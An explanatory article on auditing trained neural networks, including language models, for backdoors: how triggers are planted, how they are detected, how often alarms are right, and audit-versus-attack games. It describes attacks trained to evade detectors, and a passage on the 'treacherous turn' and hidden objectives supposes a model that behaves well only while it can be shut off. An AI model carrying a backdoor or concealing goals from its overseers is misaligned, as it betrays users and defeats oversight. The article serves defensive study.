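# Auditing Trained Neural Networks for Backdoors and Hidden Vulnerabilities

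## What is a backdoor in a trained model?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model performs about as well as a model without a backdoor until the trigger is present, and then it does what the attacker chose. For example, a road-sign classifier might label a stop sign as a speed limit, a malware filter might pass a malicious file, or a language model might answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. A trigger can be a patch of pixels, a phrase, a colour cast over a whole photograph, or a condition such as the year mentioned in a prompt. Many security researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

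Backdoors are a concern because few organisations train a large network from scratch. Most download one and adapt it, or pay someone else to train it, and much of the training data comes from the open web. Anyone who supplies the model, the training or the data could plant a backdoor, and auditors try to find out whether someone did.

The idea of a model backdoor took its present form in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which described digit and traffic-sign classifiers that passed ordinary validation but misclassified inputs that contained a chosen trigger. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, their network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect such models. Much of what follows draws on its final report, *Trojans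 in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

### A small example

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, and suppose an attacker has trained it to output "truck" whenever a small chequered patch sits in one corner. Stamping the patch onto a photograph $x$ gives a new image

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the patch pattern, $m$ is a mask with the value 1 where the patch covers the photograph and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

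A backdoored model's clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that it gets right. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. Suppose the test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 per class, and the model classifies 940 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The experimenter then stamps the patch on the 900 photographs that do not show trucks, and the model labels 873 of them "truck", so its attack success rate is 97%. The experimenter leaves out the photographs of real trucks because the model would label most of them "truck" even without the patch.

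A trigger's measured success rate can depend heavily on which images are counted. Many TrojAI triggers worked on only one class, for example by making a network classify images of class 2 as class 3. A perfect trigger of this kind scores 100% over the 100 images of its source class but 11% over all 900 images. It also helps to measure a patch's effect on an untampered network, because the patch causes a few errors even without a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports that a chequered patch lowered an untampered network's accuracy from 81.4% to 77.8% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

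### Why accuracy tests miss it

Buyers normally check a model's accuracy on clean inputs. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, the user accepts the model if its accuracy on a held-out validation set reaches some target $a^*$. The attacker has to meet that target and also change the output on inputs with the trigger. These goals hardly conflict, since the validation set contains no triggered inputs. In the digit experiment, the trigger was one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image, so the validation images gave no information about what the network would do when that corner was bright.

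Gu and colleagues tested backdoors for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The backdoored networks' error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and sometimes it was lower, so no sensible threshold on that error separates them from honest networks. Digits with the trigger failed to get the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

A tester has no realistic chance of finding a trigger by guessing at random. A patch of three by three pixels in ordinary 8-bit colour has $256^{27}$ possible settings, about $10^{65}$, before the tester varies its size or position. Patterns close to the real trigger would often work too, but this doesn't help enough. Attack success rate can therefore be measured directly only by people who already know the trigger, meaning attackers and experimenters who planted the backdoor themselves. An auditor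 with an unknown model has to use another method.

### Three ways to plant one

**Altered training data.** The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and usually switches their labels to the target class. During ordinary training, the model learns the trigger as one more feature that predicts a label. The attacker only needs control over some of the examples, and does not always need control over their labels. In "clean-label" attacks, the altered examples keep their correct labels, so a person checking them finds no mistake.

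Beyond that, studies differ in how much control they give the attacker. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an attacker who alters part of the data the victim collects from one who supplies a finished model for the victim to adapt. Gu and colleagues studied the finished-model case. Their attacker ran the training and could change the learning rate or even set weights by hand, so their success rates don't show what an attacker could achieve just by adding images to a public dataset. Their digit attack worked with backdoored images making up 10% of the training set. Reese and colleagues cite an attack on language models that needed to poison only 0.001% of the pretraining data.

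**Edited weights.** The attacker changes the numbers inside a finished model. This requires write access to the model file at some point between training and use, but no access to the original training data. TrojAI's threat model included an actor who downloads a public model from Hugging Face, the online model repository, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. The same actor could instead edit the weights directly, which generally takes far fewer examples than fine-tuning.

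**Altered code or architecture.** The attacker changes the code that defines the network, for instance by adding a path from the raw image to a small trigger detector that disturbs the later layers. The attacker must control code that the victim runs, but not the victim's data or weights. Practitioners often copy model definitions from open-source projects, which makes this attack plausible. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) also describes an attacker who inserts the malicious logic into published model files in the ONNX exchange format.

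Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared the three routes on CIFAR-10. Their attacks were meant to cause any wrong answer, so they report accuracy with the trigger instead of an attack success rate. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. They then simulated a defender who discarded the backdoored models' weights, kept the code and trained from scratch on a dataset of faces.

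| Route | Minimum the attacker must control | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 81.4% | 77.8% | – |
| Altered data (BadNets method) | some training examples | 81.2% | 10.1% | backdoor gone |
| Edited weights | the model file | 77.0% | 19.6% | backdoor gone |
| Altered architecture | the model's code | 80.2% | 10.0% | backdoor remains |

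These figures are better for the attacker than a typical run would produce. For each attack, the researchers trained 50 models and kept the one with the largest relative drop in accuracy, provided its clean accuracy was at least 75%. An attacker with enough time could select a model the same way.

Instead of using a model as is or retraining it from scratch, a user can fine-tune it by continuing its training on new data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian signs. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after a single pass through the new data, the data-poisoned one faded slowly, and the architectural one remained. This seems to conflict with BadNets, in which a backdoor planted in a US sign classifier survived retraining on Swedish signs. That classifier's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, compared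 with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. The results probably differ because Gu and colleagues, who wrote BadNets, retrained only the final, fully connected layers, while the neurons that responded to the trigger were in the convolutional layers. Fine-tuning therefore gives little assurance that a backdoor is gone unless one knows which layers were retrained.

Researchers disagree about how much buyers should worry about backdoors built into a network's architecture. Reese and colleagues left these backdoors out of TrojAI because they consider them easy to catch by comparing the network definition with the published standard and asking the seller to justify any deviation. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that even textbook networks circulate in several slightly different versions, and that automated design methods produce layouts that people struggle to read. The comparison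 seems a good check where a standard exists, but a custom design has no standard to compare it with.

### What resembles a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a network that nobody tampered with. The attacker searches for the alteration after training has finished. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, therefore lists "evasion" separately from backdoor poisoning and model poisoning. Adversarial examples and backdoors have different origins, but they can be hard to tell apart by the network's behaviour. The alteration in a typical adversarial example is tailored to one image. Researchers have also found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images, and judging by behaviour alone, these look just like backdoor triggers. Some attackers even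 use adversarial patterns as their triggers.

TrojAI had real trouble telling backdoors from natural vulnerabilities, because a detector that finds a patch with a strong effect may have found either one. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can also cause a false alarm. The test teams therefore made their models as accurate and as robust to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. That was sensible for a benchmark, but it probably makes detection easier there than in a model downloaded at random.

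Even a model trained honestly on clean data can have a "natural backdoor", a fixed trigger that works on most inputs. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 such models from the internet and report 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test reviews. They attribute most of these weaknesses to the composition of the training data.

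Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by four properties: the model is accurate, the trigger causes a misclassification, the same transformation works on most of the victim's inputs, and a human would still classify the altered input correctly. The definition doesn't require anyone to have planted the backdoor, so it also covers natural cases. More commonly, the word refers only to something planted. Tao and colleagues have a point that an attacker need not care about the difference, but someone who plants a backdoor knows the trigger from the start, whereas someone exploiting a natural weakness needs a copy of the model, some sample inputs and a successful search for a trigger.

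In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) constructed working alternative triggers for poisoned classifiers without access to the original trigger or the training data. They conclude that anyone with access to a poisoned classifier can attack it, not just the person who poisoned it. This helps auditors a little, since finding any effective trigger may be enough to raise the alarm, even if they never find the attacker's.

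A hidden objective is a different problem, in which the model pursues a goal while concealing it. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn," in which a system behaves well as long as people can switch it off and changes course once they cannot. The goal can arise without an outsider planting it. The change in behavior depends on the system's assessment of its situation, which countless inputs could alter, so there is no fixed trigger, such as a patch or phrase, to search for.

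TrojAI provides little experimental evidence on whether treacherous turns arise from training alone. The evaluation team trained agents in simple reinforcement-learning environments whose rewards favoured a treacherous turn, but none arose. The team could easily plant similar behaviour through poisoned data or imitation. Results from small agents in toy environments are weak evidence about large language models either way. But the planted behaviour shows that treacherous turns and backdoors overlap, because a turn that an attacker deliberately trains into a model is a backdoor triggered by a situation.

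### What an auditor looks for, and with what access

Which of these hidden vulnerabilities belongs in an audit depends on what the client wants to know. A natural weakness is a false alarm if the client wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, but it is a finding if the client wants to know whether anyone could steer the model with a fixed change to its input. TrojAI focused on tampering. Its detectors had to separate poisoned models from clean ones in a collection of 19,264 models, roughly half of which carried trojans. The scanners that Tao and colleagues tried, all designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones, so an audit designed to detect tampering can miss most of the natural weaknesses that would let someone steer the model.

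Adversarial examples tailored to single inputs usually belong to robustness testing. Networks that no one has tampered with have them too, so finding one is not evidence of tampering. A client may well ask about hidden objectives in a language model, but the auditor then needs a different kind of evidence from a recovered trigger.

The auditor's access also limits the audit. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the network's weights, record its internal activations, and compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift with a small change to each part of the input. Black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs.

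The two main families of TrojAI detectors relied on access to the model's internals. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model on any input. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input change that would act as a trigger. Gradients make that search practical for images, because a pixel can change by a small amount. The search is harder for text, even with full access, because words are discrete. An auditor with only black-box access cannot use weight analysis and has to search for triggers by sending queries and comparing answers. A customer who reaches a model only through a web interface cannot even check whether its architecture is standard.

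## How is a backdoor audit designed?

A backdoor audit starts from a testable claim, and published methods test different claims. The TrojAI detectors classified whole models as poisoned or clean. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, try to identify the class that a backdoored image classifier assigns to triggered images. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, classify individual prompts to image generators as triggered or clean. A prompt detector is useful to a company that wants to block attacks on a running service. It is much less useful to a buyer checking a model, because it would reveal a backdoor only if the buyer's sample happened to include a triggered prompt.

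Narrow claims are easier to test than broad ones. An auditor can look for a counterexample to "no patch covering less than 5% of the picture sends most images to one class" because the claim specifies the kind of trigger, its size and its effect, while "this model has no backdoor" specifies none of these.

### The assumed attacker

An audit result holds only against the kind of attacker the auditor assumed. The auditor has to specify what the attacker controls (data, weights or code) and what the attacker knows. Knowledge matters because an attacker who has read about a detector can train a backdoor to avoid it.

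*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a test against an attacker who tries to evade its detector. The detector monitors a language model during speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. Triggered inputs lower the acceptance rate. The attacker knew the draft model and trained against it, with an adjustable penalty on the detection signal. With a light penalty, the backdoor still worked fully, and the detector's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random triggered input above a random clean one) was 0.92. Heavier penalties pushed the AUROC towards 0.5, the level of random guessing, but the attack success rate fell to 23%, then 6%, then zero. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in image generators, where suppressing the detection signal also spoiled the images. Both teams designed the attacks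 on their own detectors, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

Theorists have to specify who picks the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) defines a game in which the attacker knows the detection strategy and chooses the original function, then receives a randomly drawn trigger and has to build a backdoor for it. The trigger is random because an attacker who chose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers do choose their own triggers, so a guarantee proved in this game doesn't automatically cover them.

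### Access, and a grey-box compromise

Providers often refuse white-box access because the weights are their product. Wang and colleagues propose a grey-box arrangement in which the provider keeps the weights and, under contract, gives the auditor intermediate signals that the model already produces.

Their case is the diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, 50 in most of their experiments. At every step the network predicts the noise in the picture. The provider logs these predictions, and the auditor computes how much each differs from its neighbour:

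$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big),$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the noise prediction at step $t$, and MSE is the mean squared difference. On clean prompts neighbouring predictions stay close. On triggered prompts they jump at certain steps, as the model turns towards the attacker's picture.

The provider also supplies 500 clean samples, from which the auditor computes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this quantity at each step. The auditor flags a prompt if the measurement exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any monitored step. With $k_t$ fixed at 3, every extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. If the measurements were normally distributed and independent, about 4% of clean prompts would exceed the threshold at least once in 30 steps. Wang and colleagues therefore vary $k_t$ from 2.5, at steps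 where clean prompts differ a lot from one another, to 6, at steps where they hardly differ.

Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, the method distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with 86.1% average accuracy. The best competing method, which inspects neuron activations, reached 75.1%, and a black-box method that compares only finished images reached 64.5%. The method's accuracy was only 74.4% against an attack that edits a few weights so that "beautiful dog" produces a zebra. Detection also got markedly worse when the service's guidance setting (how closely the image must follow the prompt) differed from the one used for the baseline, so the auditor needs a separate baseline for each setting.

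The arrangement depends on an honest provider. Wang and colleagues assume a company that unknowingly downloaded a poisoned model and wants to fix it. A dishonest company could doctor the logs, and an auditor without the weights could not recompute them. Honest companies may worry that the logs would help a rival copy the model. Wang and colleagues suggest running the detector inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that would release only the verdict and the suspicious steps, then delete the logs. They have not built or tested this version.

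### Something to compare with

An auditor needs a reference to judge whether a measurement is suspicious. TrojAI's test teams could supply thousands of models that they knew to be clean or backdoored. Someone auditing a single downloaded model rarely has anything comparable, but the original weights make a very good reference if they are still available.

Arazzi and Nocera get by with a small set of clean images and compare the classes of one model with each other. For each class they train a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the frozen weights that pushes the model towards that class. They reason that a backdoor has already built a shortcut to its target class, so the adapter for that class needs a smaller change, and one that lines up better with the existing weights. The score for class $c$ is

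$$P_c = z_C(c) - z_E(c),$$

where $C$ is the alignment of the change with the existing weights, $E$ is its relative size, and $z$ expresses how far the class lies from the median class. The class with the highest score is the suspect. But some class has the highest score in every model, including a clean one, so the ranking alone can't establish that a backdoor exists.

### The search budget, and why random testing fails

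Suppose a tester sends a language model a million prompts and finds no bad answers. If the failure rate on such prompts is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 3 in a million. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, provided future prompts come from the same distribution.

An attacker's prompts don't come from that distribution. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three specific tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $(10^5)^3 = 10^{15}$ possible three-token sequences, so a million random draws have a one-in-a-billion chance of including the trigger. If each of the million prompts instead contains a thousand random tokens, the chance rises to about one in a million. The attacker knows the trigger and can cause a failure on every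 attempt, so the tester's bound, though correct, doesn't limit what the attacker can do.

The figure of $10^{15}$ assumes that only the exact trigger works and that the tester draws tokens uniformly. Microsoft found in its research on language-model backdoors that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token is enough. If any one of the three tokens sufficed, a million random tokens would include about 30 hits. Random testing would then find the backdoor easily, but an auditor can't know beforehand whether part of the trigger will be enough.

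Auditors therefore use directed search. In a keynote talk, *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence*, Kallas (2025) treats triggered inputs as rare events and describes a black-box method that perturbs inputs slightly and follows the changes that make the model's behaviour more unusual. He reports that it takes about 50 seconds per model. Other methods need more computation as the task gets larger. Arazzi and Nocera fit two adapters per class and repeat the procedure for stability, so a ten-class model needs at least 20 fits and a thousand-class model at least 2,000.

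### The decision rule, and base rates

The auditor also has to decide in advance what result counts as an alarm. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and a model repository runs it on 100,000 uploads, of which 1 in 1,000 is backdoored. The scanner flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, about 4%, are correct.

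The same scanner looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Alarms that are right | Backdoored models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 1 in 970 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 1 in 9,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 98,000 |

The top row corresponds to TrojAI's collection, in which about half the models are poisoned. A detector that does well there could still raise far more false alarms than correct ones on a public repository. The invented error rates aren't unusually bad. Kallas reports a true positive rate above 95% and a false positive rate below 3% for his black-box method. At exactly 95% and 3%, with 1 model in 1,000 backdoored, about 3% of alarms would be correct.

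For half its alarms to be right at that base rate, the 90% scanner could wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of clean models. By the reasoning used for the million prompts, showing that a scanner meets this limit requires testing it on about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. Few published detectors have been tested on that many. Nobody knows what share of models in public repositories are backdoored, so it is hard to say how likely an alarm is to be right, but scanners plainly need much lower error rates than those that look good on a balanced benchmark.

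A decision rule can also account for uncertainty. Arazzi and Nocera run two versions of their probe, one on clean images and one on inputs generated from the model itself. In a test on 89 backdoored classifiers, the two versions named the same class for about 70% of the models, and this class was the true target 98.4% of the time. When they disagreed, the auditor kept about two candidate classes, which included the target only 63% of the time. Agreement is therefore a useful sign that the named class is correct. However, the test included only backdoored models, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate. The attacker had also poisoned a large share of the training data, 20%.

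### What follows an alarm

When only 4% of alarms are correct, deleting every flagged model would mostly punish honest developers. It makes more sense to follow a scan that takes little compute with one that takes more. If a second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 67% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because a natural backdoor in a clean model could easily set off both scanners.

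If further checks support the alarm, the owner can discard the model or try to repair it. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the auditor reports the suspicious prompt and steps, and the provider retrains the model at those steps on 100 variants of the prompt. Retraining takes about three minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 84.9% to 1.5%. Image quality on clean prompts fell in three of the four models, but a large improvement in the fourth kept the average almost unchanged.

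Repairing a clean model after a false alarm lowers its quality without removing a backdoor. To measure this loss, the experimenter needs a never-poisoned twin, a model trained in the same way but without the poison. Suppose a repair lowers a backdoored model's accuracy by four points and its twin's by three. Then three of the four points come from modifying the model at all, and one comes from removing the backdoor. *TARE* (2026) reports that none of six earlier papers on defences had made this comparison. Their published results therefore can't show how much quality a clean model loses when its owner repairs it by mistake.

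### Microsoft's account of its own scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, and explained how it had made many of these choices. The scanner looks only for backdoors in the weights and leaves malicious code to ordinary malware scanning. It assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It needs the model files but only runs the model forwards, without computing gradients or training it further. The output is a ranked list of candidate triggers, which a person must still interpret.

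Microsoft's team tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including both clean models and ones the team had backdoored. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the false-positive rate low but gives no number, which matters a great deal when few models are actually backdoored. According to Microsoft, the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It has more trouble when the response varies, as it would if an attacker wanted a coding assistant to write insecure code, and it may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside a secured build process, adversarial testing and monitoring in production.

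### The audit as a game

How much auditing to do depends on what attackers will do, and attackers respond to audits. Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic safeguarding*, model the conflict as a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker overlays a faint wave or ramp pattern on some training images of the target class, leaving their labels correct, and chooses how strong to make it. In the larger versions of the game, the attacker also chooses the poison fraction, here the share of the target class's images that carry the pattern. The defender chooses how strongly to filter the pattern out of incoming images and, in the largest version, how often to filter. The attacker's payoff is the attack success rate after filtering, or zero if clean accuracy falls below the minimum the defender will accept.

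Kallas and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They find that using full strength is not always best for either player, because a strong attack gives the defender more information and heavy filtering damages clean images. The finding about strong attacks partly reflects an assumption in their simulation. The defender's estimate of the trigger is a mixture in which the true trigger has weight $\pi\alpha$ and noise has the rest, where $\pi$ is the poison fraction and $\alpha$ the trigger strength. With $\pi = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the true trigger makes up 2% of the estimate. Because this weight rises with $\alpha$, stronger attacks are easier to undo in the simulation, but a real detector may not behave this way.

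This game leaves out the costs of attacking and defending. According to *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), a later paper on cost-aware attacks and defences (Kallas, Tannous and Faraoun, 2025) formalised the audit budget as a game. The effect of costs is easiest to see when each player has two options, as in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), which concerns cars that jointly train a model. The same game structure applies to audits if "defend" means "audit this model".

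Let an attack bring the attacker $r_A$ if nobody audits and a smaller amount $r_D$ if someone does, and let the defender lose the same amount. An attack costs $c_A$ and an audit costs $c_D$. If $c_A$ exceeds $r_A$, attacking never pays and auditing is a waste. If $c_A$ is below $r_D$, attacking pays even under audit. In between, no fixed pair of choices is stable when audits are cheap enough to be worthwhile: a constant audit stops the attacks, the defender then saves money by not auditing, and the attacks return. The equilibrium is for both sides to randomise, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

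$$p_{\text{audit}}=\frac{r_A-c_A}{r_A-r_D},\qquad p_{\text{attack}}=\frac{c_D}{r_A-r_D}.$$

The right audit rate therefore depends on the attacker's cost. With invented values of $r_A=100$, $r_D=20$, $c_A=40$ and $c_D=8$, the defender audits 75% of models, the attacker poisons 10% of them, and the defender's average loss is 10 per model, including the cost of audits. If the defender wrongly believes that an attack costs 90, it audits only 12.5% of models. Each attack then brings in 90 on average but costs only 40, so the attacker poisons every model and the defender's loss rises to 91 per model. Underestimating the attacker's cost does less harm. A defender who believes the cost is 30 audits 87.5% of models, which makes attacks unprofitable and costs the defender 7 per model for as long as it maintains that rate.

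For data poisoning, Seddik and Seddik describe the attacker's budget using two quantities, the poison fraction and the trigger strength. Altering more of the data makes the attack easier to notice in the training set, and a stronger trigger is more visible. Their budget curve gives the smallest trigger strength that achieves a given success rate at each poison fraction. If a small poison fraction requires a strong, conspicuous trigger, a moderate audit budget is enough.

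An auditor who receives only a finished model can't measure this curve, because that requires training many poisoned copies. The auditor can instead use a proxy, such as a calculation for linear models or for networks in the lazy regime, whose internal features barely change during training. Seddik and Seddik argue that such calculations overestimate how hard an attack is on networks that learn their own features, which is the more harmful error in the game above.

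## What do linear and lazy-regime models say an attack costs?

Most budget curves that theorists can derive analytically come from linear classifiers or from networks in the lazy regime, which are approximately linear in their parameters.

### The lazy regime and the neural tangent kernel

A neural network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ of an input $x$ and a long list of weights $\theta$. Training starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and moves them. If they move only a little, a first-order expansion around the starting point describes the trained network well:

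$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ gives how much the output at $x$ changes per unit change in each weight. It is evaluated at the initial weights, so training doesn't alter it. In this approximation, which theorists call the lazy regime, the network is a linear model on fixed features $\phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, and training only sets the coefficient on each feature. The output can still be a complicated function of $x$.

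The toy network $f(x)=a(bx)^2$ starts at $a=b=1$. The expansion replaces the coefficient $ab^2$ with $1+(a-1)+2(b-1)$. If training moves both weights to 1.01, the true coefficient is 1.0303 and the expansion gives 1.03. If training moves both to 1.5, the true coefficient is 3.375 and the expansion gives 2.5, so the lazy description has failed.

Very wide networks can stay close to their starting point because a huge number of weights share every adjustment. In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler made this precise with the neural tangent kernel,

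$$K(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x'),$$

which measures how similar two inputs are to the network. It is large when the weight changes that raise the output at $x$ also raise it at $x'$. They showed that for feed-forward networks the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. As Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, explain, training such a network with the squared loss is then equivalent to kernel regression, which has a closed-form answer:

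$$f(x)=y^{\top}K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x).$$

Here $X$ holds the training inputs and $y$ their labels, and the formula takes the untrained network's output to be zero.

This makes poisoning calculable, since the poisoned examples appear explicitly in the formula. Suppose the attacker adds one example $x_p$ with label $y_p$. The prediction at a test input $x_a$ then changes by

$$\frac{\tilde K(x_p,x_a)}{\tilde K(x_p,x_p)}\,\big(y_p-f(x_p)\big),$$

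where $f$ is the model without the poison and $\tilde K$ is the part of the similarity that the clean training examples don't already account for. If the clean model outputs −1 at $x_p$ and the attacker's label is +1, the bracket equals 2. A ratio of 1 would then carry the test input from −1 to +1. Nobody has to train anything to find this out.

### Two Gaussian classes and a trigger

The kernel formula gives a number for one dataset. To get a general rule, Seddik and Seddik use artificial data with two classes. The source class has mean $\mu$ and label +1, the target class has mean $-\mu$ and label −1, and both have Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the source class, adds $\alpha v$ to each of those points, and changes their label to −1. The trigger direction $v$ has length 1, so $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. Because $\pi$ is a share of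 the source class only, $\pi=1\%$ means 0.5% of the training set.

It helps to rescale the inputs so that the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, a step known as whitening. Two quantities then describe the geometry:

$$S=\sqrt{\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu},\qquad T=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

The signal strength $S$ is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between the classes, measured in units of noise. The best clean classifier has accuracy $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so $S=1.5$ gives 93.3%. $T$ is the whitened size of a trigger of strength 1, so a trigger of strength $\alpha$ moves a point by $A=\alpha T$ noise units.

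Seddik and Seddik focus on a "hidden" trigger, which is orthogonal to the class signal after whitening. A trigger that pointed towards the target class would also fool a classifier trained on clean data, so the attacker would not need to poison anything.

They represent the lazy regime with an ordinary linear classifier, $f(x)=w^{\top}x+c$, fitted by least squares. To justify this, they start with a neuron that squares the input's projection onto some direction. If that direction is random and training never changes it, it barely overlaps with the trigger in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the typical overlap is about 1/55 of the maximum, and the squared term contributes almost nothing.

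This argument covers a single neuron, but a wide network has many. About 4.7 million such frozen neurons could represent any quadratic function of a CIFAR-10 image, including one that responds to the trigger. With enough training data, a lazy network of that size need not behave like a linear classifier. The law below is most reliable for lazy networks whose fixed features don't already detect the trigger.

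### The inverse-square-root law

After whitening, only two coordinates matter, $s$ along the class signal and $t$ along the trigger. The clean classes are centred at $(S,0)$ and $(-S,0)$, and the poisoned points are centred at $(S,A)$.

Without poison, least squares gives $f=Ss/(1+S^2)$, which puts no weight on $t$. The output at the centre of the source class is $S^2/(1+S^2)$, or 0.69 when $S=1.5$.

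Now add the poisoned points. Their label is −1 but the clean fit gives them 0.69 on average, an error of 1.69. In general the error is $(1+2S^2)/(1+S^2)$. Least squares reduces it by giving $t$ a negative weight. To first order that weight is the product of the poisoned share of the training set ($\pi/2$), the distance of the poisoned points along $t$, and the error:

$$w_t\approx-\frac{\pi}{2}\,A\,\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}.$$

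So the classifier tilts by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. At test time the attacker adds the same trigger to a new source image, which moves it by $A$ along $t$ and changes the output by

$$w_tA\approx-\frac{\pi}{2}\,A^2\,\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}.$$

This is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, because the trigger strength counts once in training and once at test time. To keep the effect constant while using less poison, the attacker must hold $\pi\alpha^2$ constant, which gives the budget curve

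$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}.$$

A hundredfold cut in poison needs a trigger ten times stronger.

The first-order formula overstates the effect of a strong trigger. When the poisoned points lie far out, a small tilt is enough to give them the right output and a larger one would overshoot. Seddik and Seddik's result for rare poison includes this levelling-off. With $e=\pi\alpha^2T^2$,

$$\text{attack success rate}=\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right).$$

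For $S=1.5$ it starts at 6.7%, the clean classifier's error rate, and climbs towards 98.5%. It never gets to 100% because noise along the class signal keeps a few triggered points on the correct side. Solving for the trigger gives these strengths:

| Poisoned share of the source class | $A$ for 50% success | $A$ for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 37 | 79 |
| 0.01% | 118 | 251 |

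By this estimate, an attacker who controls one in ten thousand source images has to move each of them by about 250 standard deviations of the noise. Checking clean accuracy would not reveal the attack, because the poison shifts the boundary so that one class gains about as many errors as the other loses, and the net change is only of order $\pi^2$.

Seddik and Seddik's measurements are consistent with attack success depending only on the product $\pi\alpha^2$. With data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, poisoning 5% of the source class at strength 3 ($\pi\alpha^2=0.45$) gave an attack success rate of 82% against the linear classifier, and poisoning 2% at strength 5 ($\pi\alpha^2=0.50$) gave 86%. Across all nine combinations they report for these digits, success rises with $\pi\alpha^2$, from 15% at 0.01 to 99% at 1.25. Across their four datasets, the fitted exponent was about −1/2.

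This support is weaker than it looks because, by their description, they drew the training points from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariance as the images. The experiment therefore tests whether the algebra holds for a finite sample of 10,000 points and provides little evidence about real images. The smallest fraction on their budget curves was also 1%. They mainly argue that the law fails for networks that learn features, where they find that the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$.

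### When the training and test triggers differ

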